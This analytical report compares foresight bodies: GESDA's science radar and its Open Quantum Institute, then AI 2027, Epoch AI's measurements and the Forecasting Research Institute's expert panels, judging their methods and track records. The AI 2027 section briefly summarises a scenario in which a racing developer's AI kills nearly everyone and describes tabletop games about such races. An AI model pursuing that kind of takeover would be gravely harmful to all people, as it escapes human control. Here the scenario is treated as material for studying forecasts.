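GESDA is legally an independent, non-profit foundation, but the governments of Switzerland and the canton of Geneva approved its statutes. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, also appointed its president and vice-president, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019). The president was Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of the food company Nestlé, and the vice-president was Patrick Aebischer, a former president of EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne.

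Swissinfo reported that the foreign ministry provided 3 million Swiss francs for the pilot phase from 2019 to 2022, and that the canton and the city provided 300,000 each. GESDA says it fully matched this public money with donations. In March 2022 the Federal Council extended GESDA's mandate to 2032 and promised 3 million francs a year for ten years from 2023. The Swiss government's *Science diplomacy* says this covers just under a third of GESDA's basic costs, so those costs must be a little over 9 million francs a year.

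The announcement called the pilot phase successful. By then GESDA had published one edition of the radar and held one summit, so the government was funding it mostly for what it might achieve. Ten years of guaranteed money does at least let GESDA work on subjects that won't produce results before the next budget.

GESDA is only partly private because the state helped write its purpose, picked its leaders and pays a large share of its running costs. The Swiss government's *Democratising access to tomorrow's scientific breakthroughs* calls it "a tool of Swiss foreign policy". But scientists supply the radar's content, and private donors back particular programmes. Wellcome, a British health charity, supports a training course for leaders, and the Swiss bank UBS supports work on quantum computing.

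### How scientists fill the radar

In 2020 GESDA brought together 68 experts and used nine workshops and more than 22 interviews to ask which areas of science most needed attention in advance. Its board and academic moderators then agreed on a list. GESDA (2022) admits that the selection is biased towards the interests and worldviews of a small group. Later topics have often started as essays by invited researchers, and GESDA may form a committee on an essay's subject if it looks promising. GESDA had more than 30 such committees by the 2026 edition, and their chairs help choose the sub-topics.

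Each topic has four sub-fields. Leading researchers receive three questions in advance and discuss the sub-fields online for two to four hours. The questions cover what breakthroughs lie ahead, what stands in the way, and when researchers might overcome those obstacles, and with what consequences after 5, 10 and 25 years. Science writers turn the discussion into a brief, the participants edit it, and the chair approves it.

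GESDA tries to preserve disagreements instead of seeking consensus, unlike the organisers of many Delphi studies. This avoids the false precision of a panel whose members' views have converged. However, the briefs don't give probabilities for the breakthroughs, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone expected a given breakthrough or only one enthusiast did.

The 2021 edition covered 18 topics and drew on workshops with 104 scientists, about six per topic. To rate the topics in 2022, GESDA contacted 8,680 researchers, chosen partly for how often others cited their work. Of these, 743 replied, which is 8.6 per cent, although GESDA reports a response rate of 6.3 per cent. If each person rated one topic, there were about 27 ratings for each, so small differences between topics mean little. Most respondents were experienced researchers in Europe or North America.

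GESDA combined the answers into a score called "anticipation potential". Let *T* stand for how soon major advances are likely, *A* for how little people outside the field know about it, *X* for its effect across science and industry, and *E* for its effect on people, society and the planet. GESDA averaged the first three and gave the result a weight of 75 per cent, with 25 per cent for *E*:

*P* = 0.75 × (*T* + *A* + *X*)/3 + 0.25 × *E* = (*T* + *A* + *X* + *E*)/4.

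The earlier formula was a plain average of four parts. The current formula also weights four parts equally, but GESDA has substantially changed two of them.

| 2022 formula | Current formula |
|---|---|
| Timing: sooner scores higher | Timing: later scores higher |
| Low awareness outside the field | Openness: how unsettled the field's directions, theories and methods are |
| Effect across science and industry | Effect on science and research |
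| Effect on people, society and the planet | Effect on people, society and the planet |

Suppose two topics score 6 out of 10 on everything except timing. Under the 2022 formula, the one expected soon gets 9 for timing and the distant one gets 3, so their totals are 6.75 and 5.25. If the timing scale is reversed, the totals swap.

GESDA explains that the score now measures "scope for action, not urgency". Its reasoning, that people can shape a technology more easily while it is still far off, is close to Collingridge's. But a technology about to change society now loses points because it is close. The change also makes the new scores incomparable with those of 2022.

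### How the list has changed

The radar grew from 18 topics in 2021 to 28 rated ones in 2022, 40 in the 2024 edition and 43 in the 2026 edition, which came out in October 2025. The added topics include ecology, mathematics and fungal biology. GESDA's *Facts and Figures* reports 2,390 contributing scientists from 89 countries since the start.

GESDA described "Advanced AI" as an entirely new topic for the 2026 edition, but its 2022 list included a topic with exactly that name. It also gives the same number of predicted breakthroughs, 348, for both the 2024 and 2026 editions. With four sub-fields per topic and three time horizons for each, 43 topics should have 516 predictions. A total of 348 would fit 29 topics, so either many topics lack a full set of predictions or GESDA has not updated the count.

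### From the radar to the Open Quantum Institute

Quantum computers use quantum physics to perform certain calculations that would take ordinary computers impractically long. GESDA's scores, which were highest for ocean stewardship, would not have singled them out. In its early results, GESDA noted that governments and companies were already planning for quantum computing, and suggested giving more attention to quantum effects in biology.

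GESDA's forums of scientists and diplomats chose quantum computing anyway. GESDA's *Open Quantum Institute* says they chose it from 42 topics, although the first radar had only 18. The Open Quantum Institute's *Design Phase* says the reason was to ensure that the whole world has access to the technology and benefits from it. This is sensible, since poorer countries could easily miss out, but it was a committee's judgement and not a result of the scoring.

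Matthias Troyer of Microsoft and Fabiola Gianotti were among the speakers at a GESDA session on quantum computing in October 2021. Gianotti ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and sat on GESDA's board. Troyer then co-chaired a task force with Anousheh Ansari, the head of XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions. Troyer, Ansari and Brabeck-Letmathe proposed an Open Quantum Institute in Geneva, according to Strangeworks, a quantum software company that became a partner.

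GESDA presented the plan at its 2022 summit. CERN openlab's *CERN joins with leaders from research and industry* lists the founding supporters as CERN, the University of Geneva, the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne, Microsoft and IBM. Several makers of quantum computers and the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa were also partners.

GESDA spent 2023 developing the institute. About 130 experts contributed to the design, and UBS agreed to fund a three-year pilot. On 5 March 2024 GESDA handed the institute to CERN, which is hosting it until the pilot ends in 2026. GESDA's policy is to pass projects on once they look viable, but it stayed involved in the institute as an adviser and fundraiser.

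The Open Quantum Institute helps scientists find uses for quantum computers that would serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as better health and less hunger, and arranges access to machines. It does no research of its own. CERN originally planned to support three or four projects. A year after the launch, the institute's *Celebrating one year of OQI’s pilot phase at CERN!* (2025) reported 18 use cases in development. These are proposed applications, so the number reflects interest in the programme rather than problems solved. In December 2025 the Spanish company Qilimanjaro agreed to give the institute cloud access to its quantum computing platform, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Computing Milestone* (2025).

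GESDA describes the institute as a "multilateral governance initiative", but so far it has done more to widen access to quantum computers than to develop rules for them. The best-known danger from quantum computers is that they could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The American standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016, three years before GESDA existed. GESDA also claims a distinctive role in the events that led the UN to declare 2025 the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology. UNESCO had already made a similar decision and recommendation, and physics societies had campaigned for the year, so GESDA's share of the credit is hard to establish.

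GESDA's effect on the institute is much clearer, and few foresight organisations can show such a concrete result. CERN had run a quantum programme since 2018 and might eventually have added a social purpose, but GESDA designed the institute, recruited its partners and found a bank to fund it.

### Advanced AI on the radar

GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* divides the subject into generative AI, AI that models the physical world, AI for science, and the foundations of the field. For AI in the physical world, researchers expect simple models inside simulations after 5 years, better planning of open-ended tasks after 10, and human-like ability to handle objects and explore after 25. The brief also forecasts that AI will generate and test theories on its own after 25 years, a timeline that already looks far too late for mathematics.

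Generative AI scores relatively low because it is mature and widely known. In a presentation for the UN's trade and development body, Muñoz (2025) listed GESDA's top eight scientific trends for 2024, which included archaeology but not AI.

Giving extra weight to obscure topics resembles the "neglectedness" test that many large donors use, and it makes sense for an organisation with limited staff. But awareness of a problem is a poor measure of whether anyone has dealt with it. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, for example, but governments are still arguing about how to control it.

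The brief calls AI safety and alignment (making AI systems follow human values) "paramount" but mostly deals with them in passing. It forecasts that ethical alignment methods will reach practical use in generative AI after 10 years and that alignment will become standard after 25, the same horizon it gives for robots with human-like abilities. It includes no plan for what to do if those abilities come first, and it does not discuss companies or countries racing one another.

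According to GESDA, Michael Hengartner, who chairs its Academic Forum, told science advisers from the G20 countries that "we knew artificial intelligence would come". It was harder to say what governments should do about it. GESDA presents itself as an honest broker that widens the range of choices without recommending any, which may reassure diplomats but leaves them with little to act on.

### Breadth against conviction

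A broad scan protects well against a founder's mistakes. The Foresight Institute's reputation depended on whether Drexler was right about assemblers, while GESDA could drop any of its 43 topics and carry on. The method also draws attention to subjects that have no wealthy backer, and to neglected parts of famous subjects, as it did with quantum biology. But it can't rate a technology that nobody has proposed, so the network of scientists behind the scan limits its breadth.

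Turning a topic from the scan into an institute also takes a sponsor, a host and people with enough conviction to spend years on it. Quantum computing had the support of Microsoft, CERN and UBS, and it went ahead first, even though ocean stewardship scored higher.

GESDA's method loses a good deal of depth. A few hours with a handful of specialists is enough to describe where a field is going, but not to work out whether inspectors could verify a treaty on it. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had researchers working on AI for years. GESDA also holds longer meetings of 20 to 30 researchers, but these tend to produce broad concepts such as "Planetarised Humanity".

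GESDA is also weak at warning of dangers. It calls its workshops "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused", and scientists asked about opportunities in their own field have little reason to explain why part of it should stop. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, campaigned for limits because it feared catastrophe.

GESDA's moderate tone probably helps it attract officials. GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit* lists the heads of the UN Office at Geneva and the International Telecommunication Union among its past speakers. Such speakers give GESDA unusually good access, though their participation doesn't show that anyone changed a policy after attending.

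### The outside review and the critics

GESDA started a review of the radar in July 2025 and appointed a panel of ten, led by Stephen Toope of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. GESDA lists five subjects for the review: the choice of topics, the method, its flexibility, the format, and engagement with researchers. The list does not include whether any government or international body had done anything differently because of the radar. The panel met in February 2026 and recommended ways to strengthen the radar.

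The first edition's five-year predictions were falling due in 2026, which would have been a good time to check their accuracy. GESDA regularly rewrites its briefs, so anyone scoring those predictions has to use the 2021 text. Japan's long series of Delphi surveys shows that such a check is possible.

GESDA calls the panel independent, and most of its members came from institutions outside Switzerland. But one member was the president of EPFL, and Hengartner heads the board that oversees it. EPFL was also a founding supporter of the Open Quantum Institute. These ties don't discredit the panel, but GESDA could easily have found a reviewer without them.

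Critics objected to corporate influence from the beginning. *Nestlé and the Privatization of Water*, an article published by Transcend Media Service and the campaign group Baby Milk Action, criticised the choice of Brabeck-Letmathe as president. It added that Aebischer had sat on a steering committee at Nestlé's health business since 2015. These ties deserved scrutiny, especially because the radar later covered food systems, but they don't show that Nestlé influenced its contents.

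The companies' interest in the Open Quantum Institute is more direct. Microsoft and IBM both develop quantum computers, and a Microsoft vice-president co-chaired the task force that proposed an institute to find uses for them. Such an institute is unlikely to conclude that ordinary computers would work better, even where that is true. At GESDA's 2025 summit, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli argued for giving scientists and the public more say in research agendas. The Technical University of Munich's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* reports her concern that companies typically put convenience and short-term wealth first.

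Switzerland's interest is well known and fairly compatible with other countries' interests, because a host country benefits when governments come to it to negotiate. The risk is that GESDA will favour solutions that bring a new institution to Geneva over ones that would work better elsewhere. The Open Quantum Institute fits that pattern, although CERN, with its many member states and quantum researchers, would have been a sensible host in any case.

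## AI 2027, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute

Three non-profits founded in the 2020s quantify AI's progress, whereas GESDA's briefs give no probabilities. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a story about the near future supported by forecasting models. Epoch AI measures the computing power that goes into AI and tests what the models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probability estimates from large panels. A small group of donors worried about AI funds much of this work through grants.

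### The scenario of April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, then left and called for more openness from AI companies. In 2021 he had published a scenario covering the years to 2026 that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mentions these successes but also says that the earlier scenario got many things wrong.

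Kokotajlo wrote the new scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the text livelier. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American developer is ahead. By early 2026 the company's AI speeds up its research on algorithms by 50 per cent. China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and later steals one of OpenBrain's models. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that is better at coding than its best programmers, and by December it has superintelligence. In one ending the company keeps racing, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down to build models that people can check, and humanity survives.

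About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercise, which takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, but this is weak evidence about the real world, because the players start in the middle of a race. The exercises were probably more useful for exploring what governments would do during such a race.

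AI 2027 also paid its critics, offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. RAND's 1964 panels did not reward dissent in this way.

### Extending a trend in task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that skilled people have been timed on, and works out how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below a chosen level. In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

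*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this trend to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 such agents for every human research engineer it employed.

The forecast depends on the time horizon required and how quickly the horizon doubles. Jurkovic thought 1.5 working months would be enough, while Lifland put the requirement at 10 working years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, so they settled on a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

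If each doubling takes *d* months and the required horizon is *H* minutes, the number of doublings is *n* = log₂(*H*/15) and the wait is *nd* months. At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of 1.5 months is 250 hours, or 15,000 minutes. This is 1,000 times the 15-minute starting horizon, so reaching it takes about 10 doublings. The wait is 45 months (until December 2028) if *d* = 4.5, or 70 months (until January 2031) if *d* = 7.

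Neither date is in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic got earlier dates partly by giving a 40 to 45 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case, the wait for *n* doublings is *d*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, where *d* is the number of months the first doubling takes.

| Horizon needed | First doubling | Date if doublings stay the same length | Date if each is 10% shorter |
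|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 4.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 1.5 working months | 7 months | January 2031 | December 2028 |
| 10 working years | 4.5 months | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 10 working years | 7 months | September 2034 | December 2029 |

These dates leave out several adjustments in the full model, such as the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and AI's help with research along the way. But they show how much the shape of the curve matters. Lifland's horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but if doublings start at 4.5 months and get shorter, it delays the result by only eight months. On the same assumption, even an infinite number of doublings would take just 45 months. Some acceleration is plausible, since a person who can manage a one-month project can often manage a two-month one. But no real trend can accelerate like this for ever,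 and there were few data points to show that the acceleration had begun.

The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a very high score on it, then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as huge codebases and projects without clear feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Forecasters at FutureSearch, an outside company, used the same method, and their median estimates add up to about 75 months.

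Taking everything into account, Jurkovic gave a median date of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. The year in the title was the AI Futures Project's single most likely year, and its central estimates were later. The project added a note saying so in November 2025, seven months after publication, and by then many readers must have taken the title as the prediction.

### From coding to superintelligence

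*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a separate model to cover what happens next. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up research at each stage.

| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next with people only | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
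| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

The model's second step covers 19 years of human research, which would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25. But the speed-up grows towards 250 as the AI improves, so the step takes only about four months. Altogether, the model fits 118 years of human research into 13 months.

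The multipliers come mainly from surveys of AI researchers and from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own reasoning. Their 80 per cent range for the last human-only step is 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to beyond 2100. A model with ranges this wide can show which assumptions lead to a sudden takeoff, but it gives little support for predicting a particular month.

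### How the estimate has moved

Lifland revised both timeline models in May 2025 after criticism, and their medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced them. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because its estimate of AI's help along the way was lower.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone is a little easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so these dates aren't strictly comparable with those of April 2025.

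In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which relies mostly on a new measure, coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI lets a company's engineers work twice as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the threshold in about May 2028.

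The evidence for that doubling time is shaky. It comes largely from surveys at Anthropic, where employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But in METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much. This is reasonable if employees' enthusiasm hasn't grown faster than their productivity.

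### AI 2027 against events

The project has graded its own predictions twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The update of August 2026 put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. The result depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In the first grading, the median pace across individual predictions was 84 per cent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland preferred to average by category.

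| Statement in *AI 2027* | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents go on sale in mid-2025 but few people use them | ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and struggled to find users | Right |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Too fast |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
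| The leader's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly low |
| China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Wrong |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months behind on one index | Roughly right |
| The leader can keep out top cybercriminals by mid-2026 | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI could | Probably wrong |
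| The leader earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic earned about $33 billion in nine months | Too low |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others by late 2026 | Both happened | Right, but easy |

The figure for Anthropic follows from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which gives revenue of $17 billion for that quarter and the growth rates for the previous two. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, and that construction linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. In the scenario, the stock market also rises by 30 per cent in 2026, which nobody can score until the year ends.

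*AI 2027* was less accurate about politics than about business. It depicted the Pentagon quietly giving the leading company more work, but in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designers of the tabletop exercise thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated research engineering. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The main text for 2025 and 2026 also omits mathematical discovery, in which AI made some of its most striking advances.

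AI 2027 has a good record for such a detailed scenario, and a far better one than a forecaster who expected AI to stall. But most of its correct predictions so far extended existing trends. Its more important claim, that AI will take over AI research and advance rapidly within a year, is about 2027 and later.

### Criticism of the models

The AI Futures Project has admitted two mistakes. Its code miscalculated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the speed-up multiplier at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06, and such errors made the median forecast about nine months too early. The project also publicised a graph that didn't represent a typical run of its model. By early 2026 the real trend in task length was keeping pace with a typical run that led to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but it was rising only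 two-thirds as fast as the line on the graph.

A deeper criticism concerns the list of gaps after RE-Bench. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so each time AI closes the known gaps, researchers discover new ones. The reply is that earlier tests were obviously far from real work and this one is closer. The project partly accepts the criticism and adds some time for unknown gaps. FutureSearch endorsed the method but reached a later median date, January 2032, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Because careful people using this method reach answers several years apart, it is useful for finding out why they disagree, but officials can't use it to decide which forecast to believe.

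*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), complains that each influential model usually comes from a single small team and that nobody systematically tries to reproduce it or find its errors. It calls for adversarial testing like that in climate modelling. It also warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. RAND has some ties to these networks itself, since Kokotajlo commented on the report and Lifland tops the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting programme. AI models wrote most of the report's first drafts, and the researchers had to correct invented citations, so the report may share some blind spots with the systems it discusses.

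### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI collects data on chips, data centres, training runs and test scores, and many other forecasters use this data in their own work. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster because newer chips are much better at running them. Counting all chips sold to date, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), though Epoch AI expects that pace to slow. In September 2026, the largest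 working AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

Sarma and colleagues rate computing power among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, but note that it doesn't guarantee ability. Companies also keep their training runs secret. The AI Futures Project guessed that in 2025 nobody had trained a model with much more computing power than GPT-4.5, which came out that February, but said it was very unsure.

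Tests of AI ability soon stop being useful. The best models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam introduced in 2020, rose from about 43 per cent to 86 per cent in three years, close to the level of human experts, after which it no longer distinguished between them. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one index, so that new models can be compared with old ones even if they never took the same test. In August 2026 the leading model scored 161, and the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. A developer's revenue had typically grown tenfold for every 15 points. The AI Futures Project now uses the index in its own forecasting model, so an error in Epoch AI's work could spread to forecasts that look independent of it.

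Epoch AI also scores forecasters. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, analyses a survey in which people who followed AI closely made predictions only one year ahead. The respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by December, against an actual 81, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

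### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to remain useful for longer than other tests of AI models. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not tell the contributing mathematicians about this arrangement, which became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced an unusually high score for its o3 model. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, and rival companies had reason to wonder whether the test was fair.

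Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to some of them as a check. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of problem to practise. A verbal promise is also poor protection for a measurement that investors and governments use.

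Tests of this quality are expensive and AI companies are among the few buyers, which is a reason to accept their money on strict and public terms. Epoch AI's error was mainly secrecy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for more testing outside the laboratories, which would remove the conflict of interest.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who found that some people with no special expertise predict world events unusually well. Tetlock and his collaborators used the term "superforecasters" for the most accurate 2 per cent of participants in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies.

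In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes, according to its collected posts. Participants forecast alone at first, then debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. Unlike in a Delphi study, the institute encouraged them to persuade one another and paid for good arguments as well as accuracy. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

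Shorter-range questions allowed a partial test, and the institute published the first results in September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. The experts were less wrong on this question, but that is weak evidence that they are right about extinction, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

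### The monthly panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies and policy, who answer a survey roughly once a month. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer too. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets the institute see who changes their mind and when, which one-off surveys can't do.

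One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of this happening by 2040, although a quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less and another quarter gave at least 81 per cent. The median forecasts for it happening by 2030 were 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters.

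In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Matt Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel. Mayland gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland gave 2 per cent for 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution.

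AI took about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American concluded that it solved the problem as the Clay Institute had written it, but by using an outside force on the fluid, which many experts had not had in mind. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge produced a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. Terence Tao discusses their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Mathematicians also used AI that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

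The institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Clay Institute recognises one of these proofs by the end of 2030, a forecast of 20 per cent will score (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and Mayland's 40 per cent will score 0.36. Both are worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by forecasting 50 per cent. But Mayland's 2 per cent for 2027 will score almost perfectly, although AI solved the problems in 2026. The rules are clear, and Mayland was right to read them, but an official who looked only at the scores would misjudge how well anyone had foreseen the mathematics.

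The panel's forecasts have also lagged progress in software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured from March 2025, this implies a doubling time of about four months, slightly shorter than the one in *AI 2027*, although METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. At that pace, the time horizon would reach about 12 hours by the end of 2026, compared with three working weeks in a typical *AI 2027* trajectory.

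In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The definition is demanding because AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly every non-physical task at a reasonable cost. Even so, 2050 is more than twenty years later than Kokotajlo expects AI to replace programmers. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI over one or two years may also be underestimating it over twenty-five, though slow progress in a few kinds of work could still prove them right.

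The wording of questions has caused trouble, as it did at RAND. In one early question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. The institute wrongly reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who expects 30 per cent of colleagues to choose the fast scenario doesn't necessarily think that scenario is 30 per cent likely. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report (see the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

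Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a later survey on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. It argues that the institute's short summary called the superforecasters "bullish" and lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the complaint still matters because officials are much more likely to read the summary than the full report.

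### Use by officials

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is the US vice president, JD Vance. Few private forecasts reach someone that senior within weeks. Vance told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it, and according to the encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project*, he referred to its warnings when talking about international coordination on AI.

Decisions that the scenario changed are much harder to find. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Congressional staff have played the tabletop exercise, and it may have influenced their later work, but no law or order clearly came from it. The new models' capabilities were a more immediate cause of the Commerce Department's action in June 2026.

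Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have had a less visible influence, through other people's reports. Sarma and colleagues use data from both in their advice to the US government. They also explain that officials often ignore forecasts because knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening doesn't help them judge whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the date of AGI would change if governments restricted chips. Such forecasts would be more useful but harder to score, because only one of the policies being compared is ever adopted.

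### Forecasts that alter behaviour

Gordon and Helmer recognised in 1964 that publishing a forecast may change the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe how this could happen with AGI. A forecast that AGI is near attracts money and talented people, which may bring it nearer, while a sceptical forecast may reduce investment and delay it. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

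A scenario can have an effect without being a forecast. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an analysis firm, published what it called a thought experiment, set in June 2028, in which AI had pushed American unemployment to 10.2 per cent. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* reports that share prices fell after it appeared. Investors were already nervous about AI, so the essay probably wasn't the only cause.

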